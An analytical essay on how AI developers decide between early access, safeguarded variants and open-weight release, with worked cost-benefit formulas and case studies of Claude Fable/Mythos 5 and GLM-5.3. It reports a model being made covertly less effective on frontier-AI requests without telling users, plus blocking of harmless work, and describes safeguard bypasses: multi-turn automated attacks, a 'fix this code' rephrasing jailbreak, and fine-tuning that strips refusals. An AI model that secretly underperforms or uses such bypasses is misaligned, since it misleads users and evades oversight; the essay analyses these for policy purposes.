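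A rival's release can also end the head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A 24-week head start lasts just under 6 months. If a rival published an equally capable model after 12 weeks, attackers would no longer need Anthropic's, and another 12 weeks of delay would mainly hold back ordinary users. A company should review the end date whenever a rival releases a comparable model.

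Slow patching may be a bigger problem. Landolt and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview helps defenders write and test patches as well as find flaws. If it only helped them find flaws, and patching stayed as slow as with Opus 4.6, the defender would ship the patch after 11.8 weeks, about the same time as the attacker's exploit. The defender would lose its lead but still be better off than after a public release. The Glasswing figures suggest that this is a danger for volunteer projects, which had fixed few of the reported flaws. Companies that repair their own code can move faster.

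The researchers' own analysis supports this, because the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on defender welfare. Anthropic could therefore improve the result without a longer delay by paying for more people to check and fix flaws. It could also end a head start once users have installed a certain share of the fixes, instead of on a fixed date.

The success rates are also uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from test results and the companies' own reports. Five roles played by one model are likely to share its errors, so the spread of their answers probably understates the uncertainty. One of the estimated rates implies that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs over three weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but the paper's introduction reports that this now takes hours. If it does take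 hours, attackers could exploit many flaws while users were still installing the patches, even without the newest model. The paper finds that its results depend little on this rate, but it would be worth testing much higher values.

The model covers only cyber security, where defenders can remove a danger by fixing the software. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that reaches every user within nine weeks. If an AI model could help someone design a pathogen, a 24-week head start might help vaccine researchers make progress, but they would be unlikely to develop, test and distribute a vaccine in that time. Early access would therefore not make a later release to everyone safe.

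## Can a less dangerous version be released instead?

A company can limit what a model will do and release this capability-limited variant to everyone without vetting them, unlike early access, which limits who can use the model and when. One way to make the variant is to filter the training data, but if the company has already trained the model, it has to limit that model instead.

### Five ways to limit a finished model

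| Method | What it blocks | What it costs ordinary users | How durable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Requests like those in the training examples | Very few wrong refusals | Persistent users can often get past it |
| Classifiers, separate AI systems that block or reroute dangerous requests | Whole subjects, if the company wishes | Weaker answers, or none, to harmless questions on those subjects | Experts may need days to get past good ones, and the company can update them |
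| Unlearning, further training that removes chosen knowledge | Particular facts and skills | Possibly some knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Users can supply the missing facts, and fine-tuning may restore them |
| Withheld tools or functions | Tasks that depend on them | Less convenience, and some software that stops working | Poor if users can connect tools of their own |
| A smaller, weaker or distilled model | Abilities that only the stronger model has | Worse results on hard tasks | It lasts until weaker models catch up |

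Refusal training causes ordinary users very little trouble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in tests with one-message requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 gave no harmful help in response to 97.09% of the harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of the harmless ones. But a determined attacker won't stop after one message. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could continue for up to 400 turns, go back after a block, and split a hacking task into smaller pieces. It completed most of its tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers to block cyber requests.

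With Fable 5's classifiers on, the same attacker completed only 5% of the tasks. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. On a set of tasks that involved writing software exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model may already have done some useful work.

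Experts can still get past the classifiers. Anthropic expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top specialists. The UK's AISI got answers to single questions about hacking in a few hours, and after about two more days it could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's bug bounty, but it tested the safeguards less severely than real attackers would. Most attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

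Classifiers also don't restrict someone who steals the weights, because they are separate from the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

Unlearning changes the model's weights, so a company that uses it must keep a second copy of the model for vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues found that hostile fine-tuning undid related safeguards added after training far more easily than it undid data filtering, which suggests that unlearning may be fragile too. A company can prevent this attack by hosting the model and not offering fine-tuning, but users can still paste the missing facts into their prompts.

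A company can also withhold particular functions. In September 2026, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, because distillers had used this to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the change will eventually affect a small number of customers' custom software. Withholding a tool achieves little if people can get it elsewhere. For example, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins using open-source software that customers could connect to a model themselves.

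The last method in the table, releasing a different model, removes more danger on some tasks than on others. When given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But on a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. If the company distils a smaller model instead, it can leave dangerous subjects out of the training examples, though the smaller model may still learn general skills that attackers can use.

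Ordinary users may lose little from a weaker model if it is newer. Opus 5, which Anthropic launched within two months of Fable 5, was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But the progress that makes a newer, weaker model more useful also makes it more dangerous. Anthropic reports that by November, Opus 5.5 without safeguards could find 81.3% of the flaws in a test of published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, which the company had restricted to vetted users in September, found 78.3%.

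### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while the partners in Project Glasswing received Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. Through the API, the request fails by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer it. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

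Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that its filters miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Soon after the launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as "quite sensitive" but considered the approach consistent with Anthropic's stated concerns.

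The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 passed most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block partly because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

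With this launch, Anthropic also began keeping data from customers of both versions for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it.

At launch, Fable 5 had another limit. If users asked for help building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, Anthropic made the model less effective without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Two days after the launch, Anthropic updated its system card to say that Opus would answer these requests too, and it promised to notify users.

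A hidden limit is especially harmful because users can't work around it. A researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that an idea is bad, when another model would have shown that it was good. The critics also objected to the limit itself. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers who might not have comparable safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* replied that it was as if Microsoft banned people from using Windows to write competing programs. The same limit can slow developers with weaker safeguards and also hinder competition, so an analyst should ask which specific harm each block prevents.

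### What changed by November

After restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic loosened the limits in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 | A new classifier blocks a reported bypass, but flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model |
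| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in the coding tool Claude Code. Users can look for software flaws but not write exploits |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cyber security and 40% in biology |

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from early testing in three Anthropic products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Multiplying the shares that remained after each reduction puts cyber blocks at about 16% of their Fable 5 level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the steps in different products.

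Blocks can become rarer because the classifiers make fewer mistakes or because the company permits more, and both happened here. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier, describing harmless uses in more detail. In September, it decided to let the public look for software flaws. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but this describes how hard they are to get past rather than how much they allow.

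Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), exploit writing, and most biology research. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Since September, some business customers have been able to avoid the 30-day retention.

### Why under 5% of sessions can be more than 5% of the value

Suppose people hold 1,000 sessions with a model, and 950 of them are for everyday help worth 1 unit each. In the other 50, security engineers and biologists would get help worth 10 units each from the full model, so the total value is 950 + 500 = 1,450 units. If the classifiers switch only those 50 sessions to the weaker model, and it provides 60% of the value, users lose 200 units, or about 14% of the total. If the weaker model is no use at all in those sessions, they lose 34%.

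The loss could also be under 5%. If all 1,000 sessions were worth 1, the same interventions would remove only 2% of the total value. An affected session may also lose little, if its only rerouted question hardly mattered. To estimate the loss, an analyst needs to know what people were trying to do and how much worse the weaker model is at it. On the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.8 succeeded only a tenth as often as Mythos 5, so a penetration tester could lose almost all the value, though someone reproducing known flaws would lose much less.

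An average also doesn't show how unevenly the interventions affect users. A biologist may see them in nearly every session, while a novelist sees none. If the biologist switches to another company's model, the share of sessions with interventions falls, even though the limit has done more harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

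Rates of wrong refusal don't measure this drawback either. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests through the API in Anthropic's tests, but a user whose question goes to Opus may get a worse answer rather than a refusal.

Comparing the two versions on the same test better measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards lowered the score by about 8%. On a test of scientific computing, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 was less than one percentage point. Such tests would still need to match the work people do.

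### Scoring a limited version

In the board's worked example, immediate release had a benefit of 100 and a possible harm of 800, while the limited variant had a benefit of 85 and a possible harm of 200. An analyst could build the variant's figures from separate estimates:

expected value = *K* − *W* − *p* × [(1 − *f*) × *H*₁ + *f* × *H*₂].

Here *K* is the benefit kept if the limit blocks only what the company intends, and *W* is the loss from wrongly blocked requests. The chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, as before, and *f* is the chance that the limit fails. *H*₁ is the harm a dangerous model does if the limit holds, and *H*₂ is the harm if it fails.

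Suppose the company loses 10 by blocking legitimate work on dangerous subjects, so *K* is 90, and wrong blocks lose it another 5. The limit prevents 90% of the harm while it holds, so *H*₁ is 80 and *H*₂ is 800. If the limit has a one-in-six chance of failing, the average harm is 200, as in the original example. At *p* = 0.10, the variant is worth 90 − 5 − 20 = 65.

The variant's value depends heavily on *f*. At *p* = 0.10, it is 77 − 72*f*. Starting with vetted users was worth 60, so that is the better choice if *f* is above about 24%. If the limit is certain to fail (*f* = 1), the variant is worth only 5, less than the 20 from releasing the model without limits, because users still face the blocks but get no protection.

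For a hosted model, *f* can also stand for the share of time during which attackers have a working bypass. If they need 30 days to find one and the company needs six days to notice and fix it, they have a bypass for 6 of every 36 days, or one-sixth of the time. If the company halves its repair time to three days, the share falls to about 9%. Doubling the time attackers need to find a bypass has the same effect. This definition works only if harm builds up gradually. If an attacker can do most of the harm in an afternoon, *f* should be the chance that anyone finds a bypass.

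Some bypasses also matter much more than others. Anthropic and several of its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much it lets people do that they couldn't do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A bypass that only lets people find flaws that weaker models can also find would hardly change *H*₁.

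Even an accurate classifier blocks many harmless requests, because so few requests are malicious. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of them but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each malicious one. The classifier is still worth using if the average malicious request would do more harm than 101 wrong blocks. That is plausible for requests about building a biological weapon, but less so for requests for help with spam.

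The formula also shows when a wider safety margin is worthwhile. Suppose a wider margin raises the loss from wrong blocks from 5 to 10 but halves the chance of failure to one in twelve. If the model is dangerous, the average harm falls from 200 to 140. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the wider margin prevents an average of 60*p* in harm and adds 5 in losses, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 8.3%. A company that is still unsure about a new model may therefore start with a wide margin and narrow it later, as Anthropic did.

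### Blocking the people who need it most

The abilities a company most wants to block are often the ones that security engineers and biologists most need. Security engineers look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

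An exercise in Anthropic's system card shows why it is hard to make a model less dangerous without also making it less useful. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease with help from Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three didn't. Two of the three non-specialists produced better plans than any of the specialists, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of expertise, though six pairs are too few to prove much. A laboratory that can't afford a specialist would want this kind of help, and so would a group trying to make a weapon.

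The critics' best example is the bypass that led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. According to Willison (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris reported that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Willison argues that coding models are meant to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. If a classifier blocks this work, the flaw remains and an attacker could find it with another model.

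There is a strong argument for letting a model find and fix software flaws, which Anthropic began to allow in September. The argument for letting it write exploits is weaker, since defenders can often repair flaws without them, although penetration testers need them. The case for blocking usually harmless work is stronger in biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody can send out a patch.

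A developer can also give the blocked abilities back to people it has vetted. Anthropic can do this without further training because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. It can lift only the safeguards that get in a user's way. Under its plan for biologists, for example, the cyber safeguards would stay in place. Some customers don't need vetting. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cyber verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. These customers get the model's help with defence but can't give it arbitrary requests.

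However, biologists had to wait for access. In June, Anthropic said some would get it in the coming weeks, but in August it wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its access programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

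An analyst can include this wait in the score. In the example, the company lost 10 by blocking legitimate work over two years. Suppose 60% of this work belongs to people the company could vet. Giving them access immediately would recover 6, while making them wait six months would recover only 4.5. Faster vetting therefore gains 1.5, which is worthwhile unless the additional attackers it lets in do more harm than that.

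## When do open weights belong on the list?

Classifiers, vetting and blocked subjects work only while a company controls its model. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can switch these limits off or train them away. A company should therefore consider open weights only if it could accept the harm the model might cause with no safeguards at all.

### What a company gives up

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who is using the model or close an abuser's account. If it finds a flaw, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, adds that the developer can't ensure that generated text and images carry a watermark, because users can remove it.

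Users can even weaken the safeguards by accident. If a shop fine-tunes a model on harmless customer service records, the model may become less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Removing the safeguards from a large model takes skill and computing power, but once one person succeeds, they can upload the altered model for everyone else, including people who could never have altered it themselves. If 1,000 people try and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

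Releasing open weights also means the company can't fix bypasses. In the earlier example of a hosted model, the company kept fixing them, so attackers had a working bypass only one-sixth of the time. With open weights, attackers who spent 30 days finding a bypass would then have it for the other 700 days of a two-year period, or about 96% of the time. At *p* = 0.10, that change alone would cut the value of the limited variant from 65 to about 8.

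A company can't take back weights it has published, so hosting a model first has the advantage of letting it decide about publishing later. This doesn't justify hosting the model forever. There will always be more to learn, so a company that hosts a model "for now" should say what it is waiting to find out.

### The case for publishing

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days because of a government directive. Neither a developer nor a government can remotely switch off a model that a customer has downloaded.

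Cybersecurity defenders have a particular reason to want this independence. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach after American frontier models refused to help investigate. An attacker can avoid such refusals by using an altered open-weight model, so strict limits on hosted models can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Their privacy then doesn't depend on a host's promises of confidentiality, which the commentary in AI Frontiers calls "parchment guarantees". Users can also adapt the model to languages and professions that its developer neglects. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, though these counts don't show how many were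 useful.

With open weights, researchers can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Bucknall and Trager found that many researchers need more access than an ordinary API gives. Researchers with their own copy can also repeat an experiment years later, even if a host has withdrawn the model. They can't repeat the training unless the developer also publishes the training data and code.

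The broadest argument for open weights is that they limit the concentration of power. If a few companies host all the best models, they decide who may use them, for what, and at what price. Publishing the weights means those companies no longer control these decisions, which matters especially in countries without a frontier developer. But only a few companies can afford to train such models, and AI Frontiers' commentary acknowledges that they may stop sharing them or attach restrictive licences.

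A company can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights.

| Benefit | How much could another option provide? |
|---|---|
| Independent scrutiny | Much of it, if auditors get full access and may publish their findings |
| Research that needs the weights | Much of it for established laboratories, through vetted downloads or a research API, but little for unknown students |
| Private and local use | Some, if the company licenses copies to selected customers |
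| Defence without reliance on a few providers | Some, through trusted access, but the provider can still refuse or lose the ability to serve |
| Less concentrated power | Very little, because the company still chooses the users |

Publication is therefore most valuable to people who can't get the company's permission or can't risk depending on it. Nobody has measured this value well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. It cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but a company can learn little from this about the value of publishing one more model.

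### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer can play the attacker to estimate the worst case before it publishes a model's weights. In an August 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber security, then compared it with two kinds of existing model.

The closed model o3 served as a reference point because OpenAI had already rated it below "High" risk in both fields. Comparison with open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, helped show how much risk a release would add, since attackers could already download those models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall and added little to what other open-weight models could do.

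A small marginal risk doesn't mean a model is harmless. According to Zhang, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test of practical biological know-how. A company that compares its model only with rivals could miss how capable all of them have become.

A developer's own attack can also underestimate what others will manage with more time, better data or a method nobody has invented yet. Z.ai's models give an idea of how large this error could be. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the open-weight release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days later. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model and every improvement came from post-training.

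| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws found | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: progress in exploiting real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed within two hours | 29 | 105 |

Another well-equipped company or a state might have made similar gains starting from the published GLM-5.2, though an amateur could not have. But anyone assessing in June how dangerous GLM-5.2 could become would have had to foresee that its ability to exploit flaws would double.

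Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend testing fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another. They also recommend that auditors get full access to the weights and that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in the model's training, tools or form of release.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

Researchers have found few safeguards other than filtering the training data that reliably survive tampering. Concordia AI and Z.ai's review, published 15 months after OpenAI's study, reports that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a downloader can make. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge without removing it, and researchers have recovered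 it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Developers may not notice these weaknesses, because some tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. According to the review, developers should therefore report a wider range of uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Making safeguards modestly more durable would achieve little. In the two-year example, if a safeguard lasted 60 days instead of 30, a working bypass would exist 92% of the time instead of 96%. The safeguard would have to last a year to bring that down to half. A hosted model's safeguards don't need to last nearly as long, because the host can keep replacing those that fail.

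One proposed solution is to encrypt parts of the model so that only people with a key can run or modify it. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model. If it worked, the developer would again decide who could use or change the model, so users would lose some of the independence that makes open weights valuable.

Anyone who downloads the model can easily disable separate filters that check requests and answers. These filters are still worth including because they prevent some accidental misuse and give honest businesses a starting point for their own safeguards.

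### Three zones and several channels

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restricts or stages release, for example by hosting the model or giving vetted researchers access |
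| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats or cyber attacks | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on how quickly software makers patch vulnerabilities. Developers should also set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open weights than for a hosted model, because every kind of attacker can get the weights once they are published.

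The yellow zone reflects the framework's view that the question is often how to provide access to a model, not whether to release it. This improves on a go/no-go choice because a developer who would otherwise argue about publication can host the model, let auditors examine it, or let approved users download it.

However, release to approved users can be harder to reverse than it looks, because a user who downloads the model can leak it, and a leak is permanent. The risk grows with every organisation the company approves. The company should test the model for the worst case before allowing downloads, as it would before publishing the weights.

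The framework also gives developers less help with the last step, from hosting a model to publishing its weights. They must weigh the four considerations in a "holistic judgment", without a formula, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. If a model in the red zone is already public, its developer can't suspend the release, and other people have to limit the damage.

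### Who has to prove what?

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to release models only as openly as their demonstrated safety justifies. They wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Under their proposal, most models could stay open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank vets people who want its health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without holding its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release in any of these ways.

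Özcan and colleagues argue that common standards are necessary because companies treat similar models so differently. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As they acknowledge, those benchmarks didn't match Anthropic's measures of risk, so the comparison is better evidence that the companies differ in caution than that the models are equally dangerous.

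The commentary in AI Frontiers reverses the burden of proof: it would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if strong evidence showed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures couldn't reduce. It points out that others can also prevent harm, such as banks that block payments and suppliers that control the ingredients for weapons. This argument is good where such barriers work, but weaker for cyberattacks on unpatched software.

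Neither standard is workable if applied strictly. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Requiring proof of safety would therefore keep every frontier model closed, while waiting for proof of danger could mean acting only after attackers already had the weights. But both sides support outside evaluation before release, so they mainly disagree about what to do when the results are unclear.

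The board's worked example helps to locate this disagreement. With its figures, publishing the weights adds 30 to the benefit of immediate hosted release and, if the model is dangerous, 1,200 to the harm. It is better than hosting if

*p* × 1,200 < 30,

which means a chance of danger below 2.5%. Someone who values independence from the company more highly might put the extra benefit at 120, which raises the limit to 10%. Someone who thinks attackers already have good substitutes would lower the extra harm. These are reasonable disagreements, but a board can't settle them by debating whether openness is good in general.

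When test results are unclear, hosting the model while testing continues is usually the safer choice, because the company can still publish the weights later. Hosting doesn't serve people who need a local copy, so the company should offer them vetted downloads where it can.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. The API opened on 19 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026). Z.ai announced the public release of the weights on 28 August.

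According to the model card, the reason for caution was that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had not intended such a large increase in the model's ability to exploit them. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Li Zixuan, a manager at Z.ai, said the company had added two weeks of safety assessment because of the model's cyber abilities.

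Z.ai also planned to make the model safer during this time. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that the company wanted to limit the model's ability to attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. Only selected partners and verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

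The framework presents this release as an example of choosing the right channel, with vetted partners getting access first. But coding subscribers could use the model on the day it was announced, so that order seems to fit the sensitive functions better than the model as a whole.

Apart from one unusual condition, the licence is close to the MIT licence, which allows almost any use (noze, *GLM-5.3*). Under that condition, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using GLM-5.3 commercially (quoted in Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition may encourage large cloud companies to add safeguards, but it doesn't stop a criminal with a private copy. People could download the weights without approval, and had done so more than 94,000 times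 by 2 September.

A model's size somewhat limits the danger of releasing its weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that even the most compressed version of the model takes up 217 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary computer. He argues that publication helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for API access. But as he notes, no provider can block a user who runs the model privately, which is what a serious attacker would want to do.

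In two weeks, Z.ai could have repeated its cyber tests on the hardened model, tried to strip out the new safeguards, and asked outsiders to do the same. Government testers can work at this speed. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

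Fourteen days would have been too short to answer other questions. Safeguards that nobody broke in that time could still fail on day 15, and attackers would then have a working bypass for 98% of the next two years. Monitoring hosted users would not have revealed much either, because Z.ai had announced when it would release the weights, and a patient attacker could avoid being monitored by waiting until then. Defenders also got only a short head start. Landolt and colleagues estimate that even a defender using Claude Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to find a flaw and ship a patch.

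Cornelißen observes that outsiders can't tell what the hardening achieved. The model card contains no results from the safety assessment, and its exploit scores are identical to those KrASIA reported at launch. Either the hardening didn't lower the scores or Z.ai didn't publish new ones. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user complained that the model refused more requests than its predecessor. One complaint is weak evidence, and refusals are among the easiest safeguards to remove.

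The delay still sacrificed little of the benefit. In the earlier open-weights example, with a 5% chance of danger and benefits spread over two years, waiting two weeks would lose about 2.5 of the 130 in benefits. A test would make up for that loss if it caught just 3% of dangerous models and a bad result stopped publication. Z.ai set the date before it had finished the assessment, and the launch reports mention no result that would have made it keep the weights private.

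## How should the list be drawn up, and who controls it?

A company has more choices if it draws up its list before it makes promises like Z.ai's commitment to a publication date for GLM-5.3. It will also think of more options if it starts from what it wants to achieve.

### Objectives before options

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, argues in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually make decisions in the wrong order, looking for alternatives first and neglecting the values those alternatives should serve. Keeney (2021) advises managers to define the decision, identify a complete set of objectives, and then create alternatives.

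*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) tested how well people think of alternatives for important personal decisions when the good ones are not all obvious. In the first of its five studies, people thought of fewer than half of their alternatives, and those they missed were on average as good as those they found. In the other four, people thought of more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts. A later experiment, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that such prompts improved the alternatives of all participants, whatever their experience.

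A first list of objectives will probably be incomplete too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people left out nearly half of the objectives that were relevant to them, and that the missing ones mattered almost as much as the rest. According to *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, people think of more objectives when someone gives them categories to consider, or warns them that their list has gaps and challenges them to add to it. For a model release, the categories might be users, people who never use the model, rivals and the company itself.

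The company should write down its commercial aims as well. If managers leave revenue out, it will still affect which options they propose, but nobody will be able to see how.

| Objective | An option it suggests |
|---|---|
| Let ordinary users benefit soon | Host a version with dangerous subjects blocked |
| Help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them | Give defenders early access, and pay people to write and test patches |
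| Keep hospital records private | License copies of the model to vetted hospitals |
| Let outsiders check the company's claims | Offer a research API |
| Keep the ability to reverse the decision | Host the model before deciding whether to publish its weights |
| Avoid giving one company too much power | Publish the weights of a smaller model, or let a neutral board choose the early users |
| Earn back the cost of training | Start with paying customers |

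A board that asked only how to release a model would probably miss the option of paying people to write patches, because that is not a way to release one.

The people in these studies were making decisions that mattered to them personally. A company's managers may disagree about its objectives. Prompts won't settle that disagreement, but they can produce an option for each manager's main concern, so that no one has to argue for their concern by voting against every other option.

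### From 288 combinations to a few plans

Decision analysts often use a strategy table to combine partial ideas into options. Each column lists the choices for one part of the decision, and people build an option by picking one entry from each column.

| Users | Parts | Capability | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Answers from a hosted model | Full | Now | None |
| Vetted organisations | Hosted answers and fine-tuning | Dangerous subjects blocked by classifiers | In 3 months | The model passes an outside test |
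| Paying customers | Weights | A smaller model | In 6 months | |
| Everyone | | | In 12 months | |

This table gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 combinations. Nobody could analyse them all, but the company can discard most of them without estimating any probabilities. This example assumes that the outside test takes three months.

| Reason for the cut | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Full table | 288 |
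| The company can't release today on the basis of a test that takes three months | 252 |
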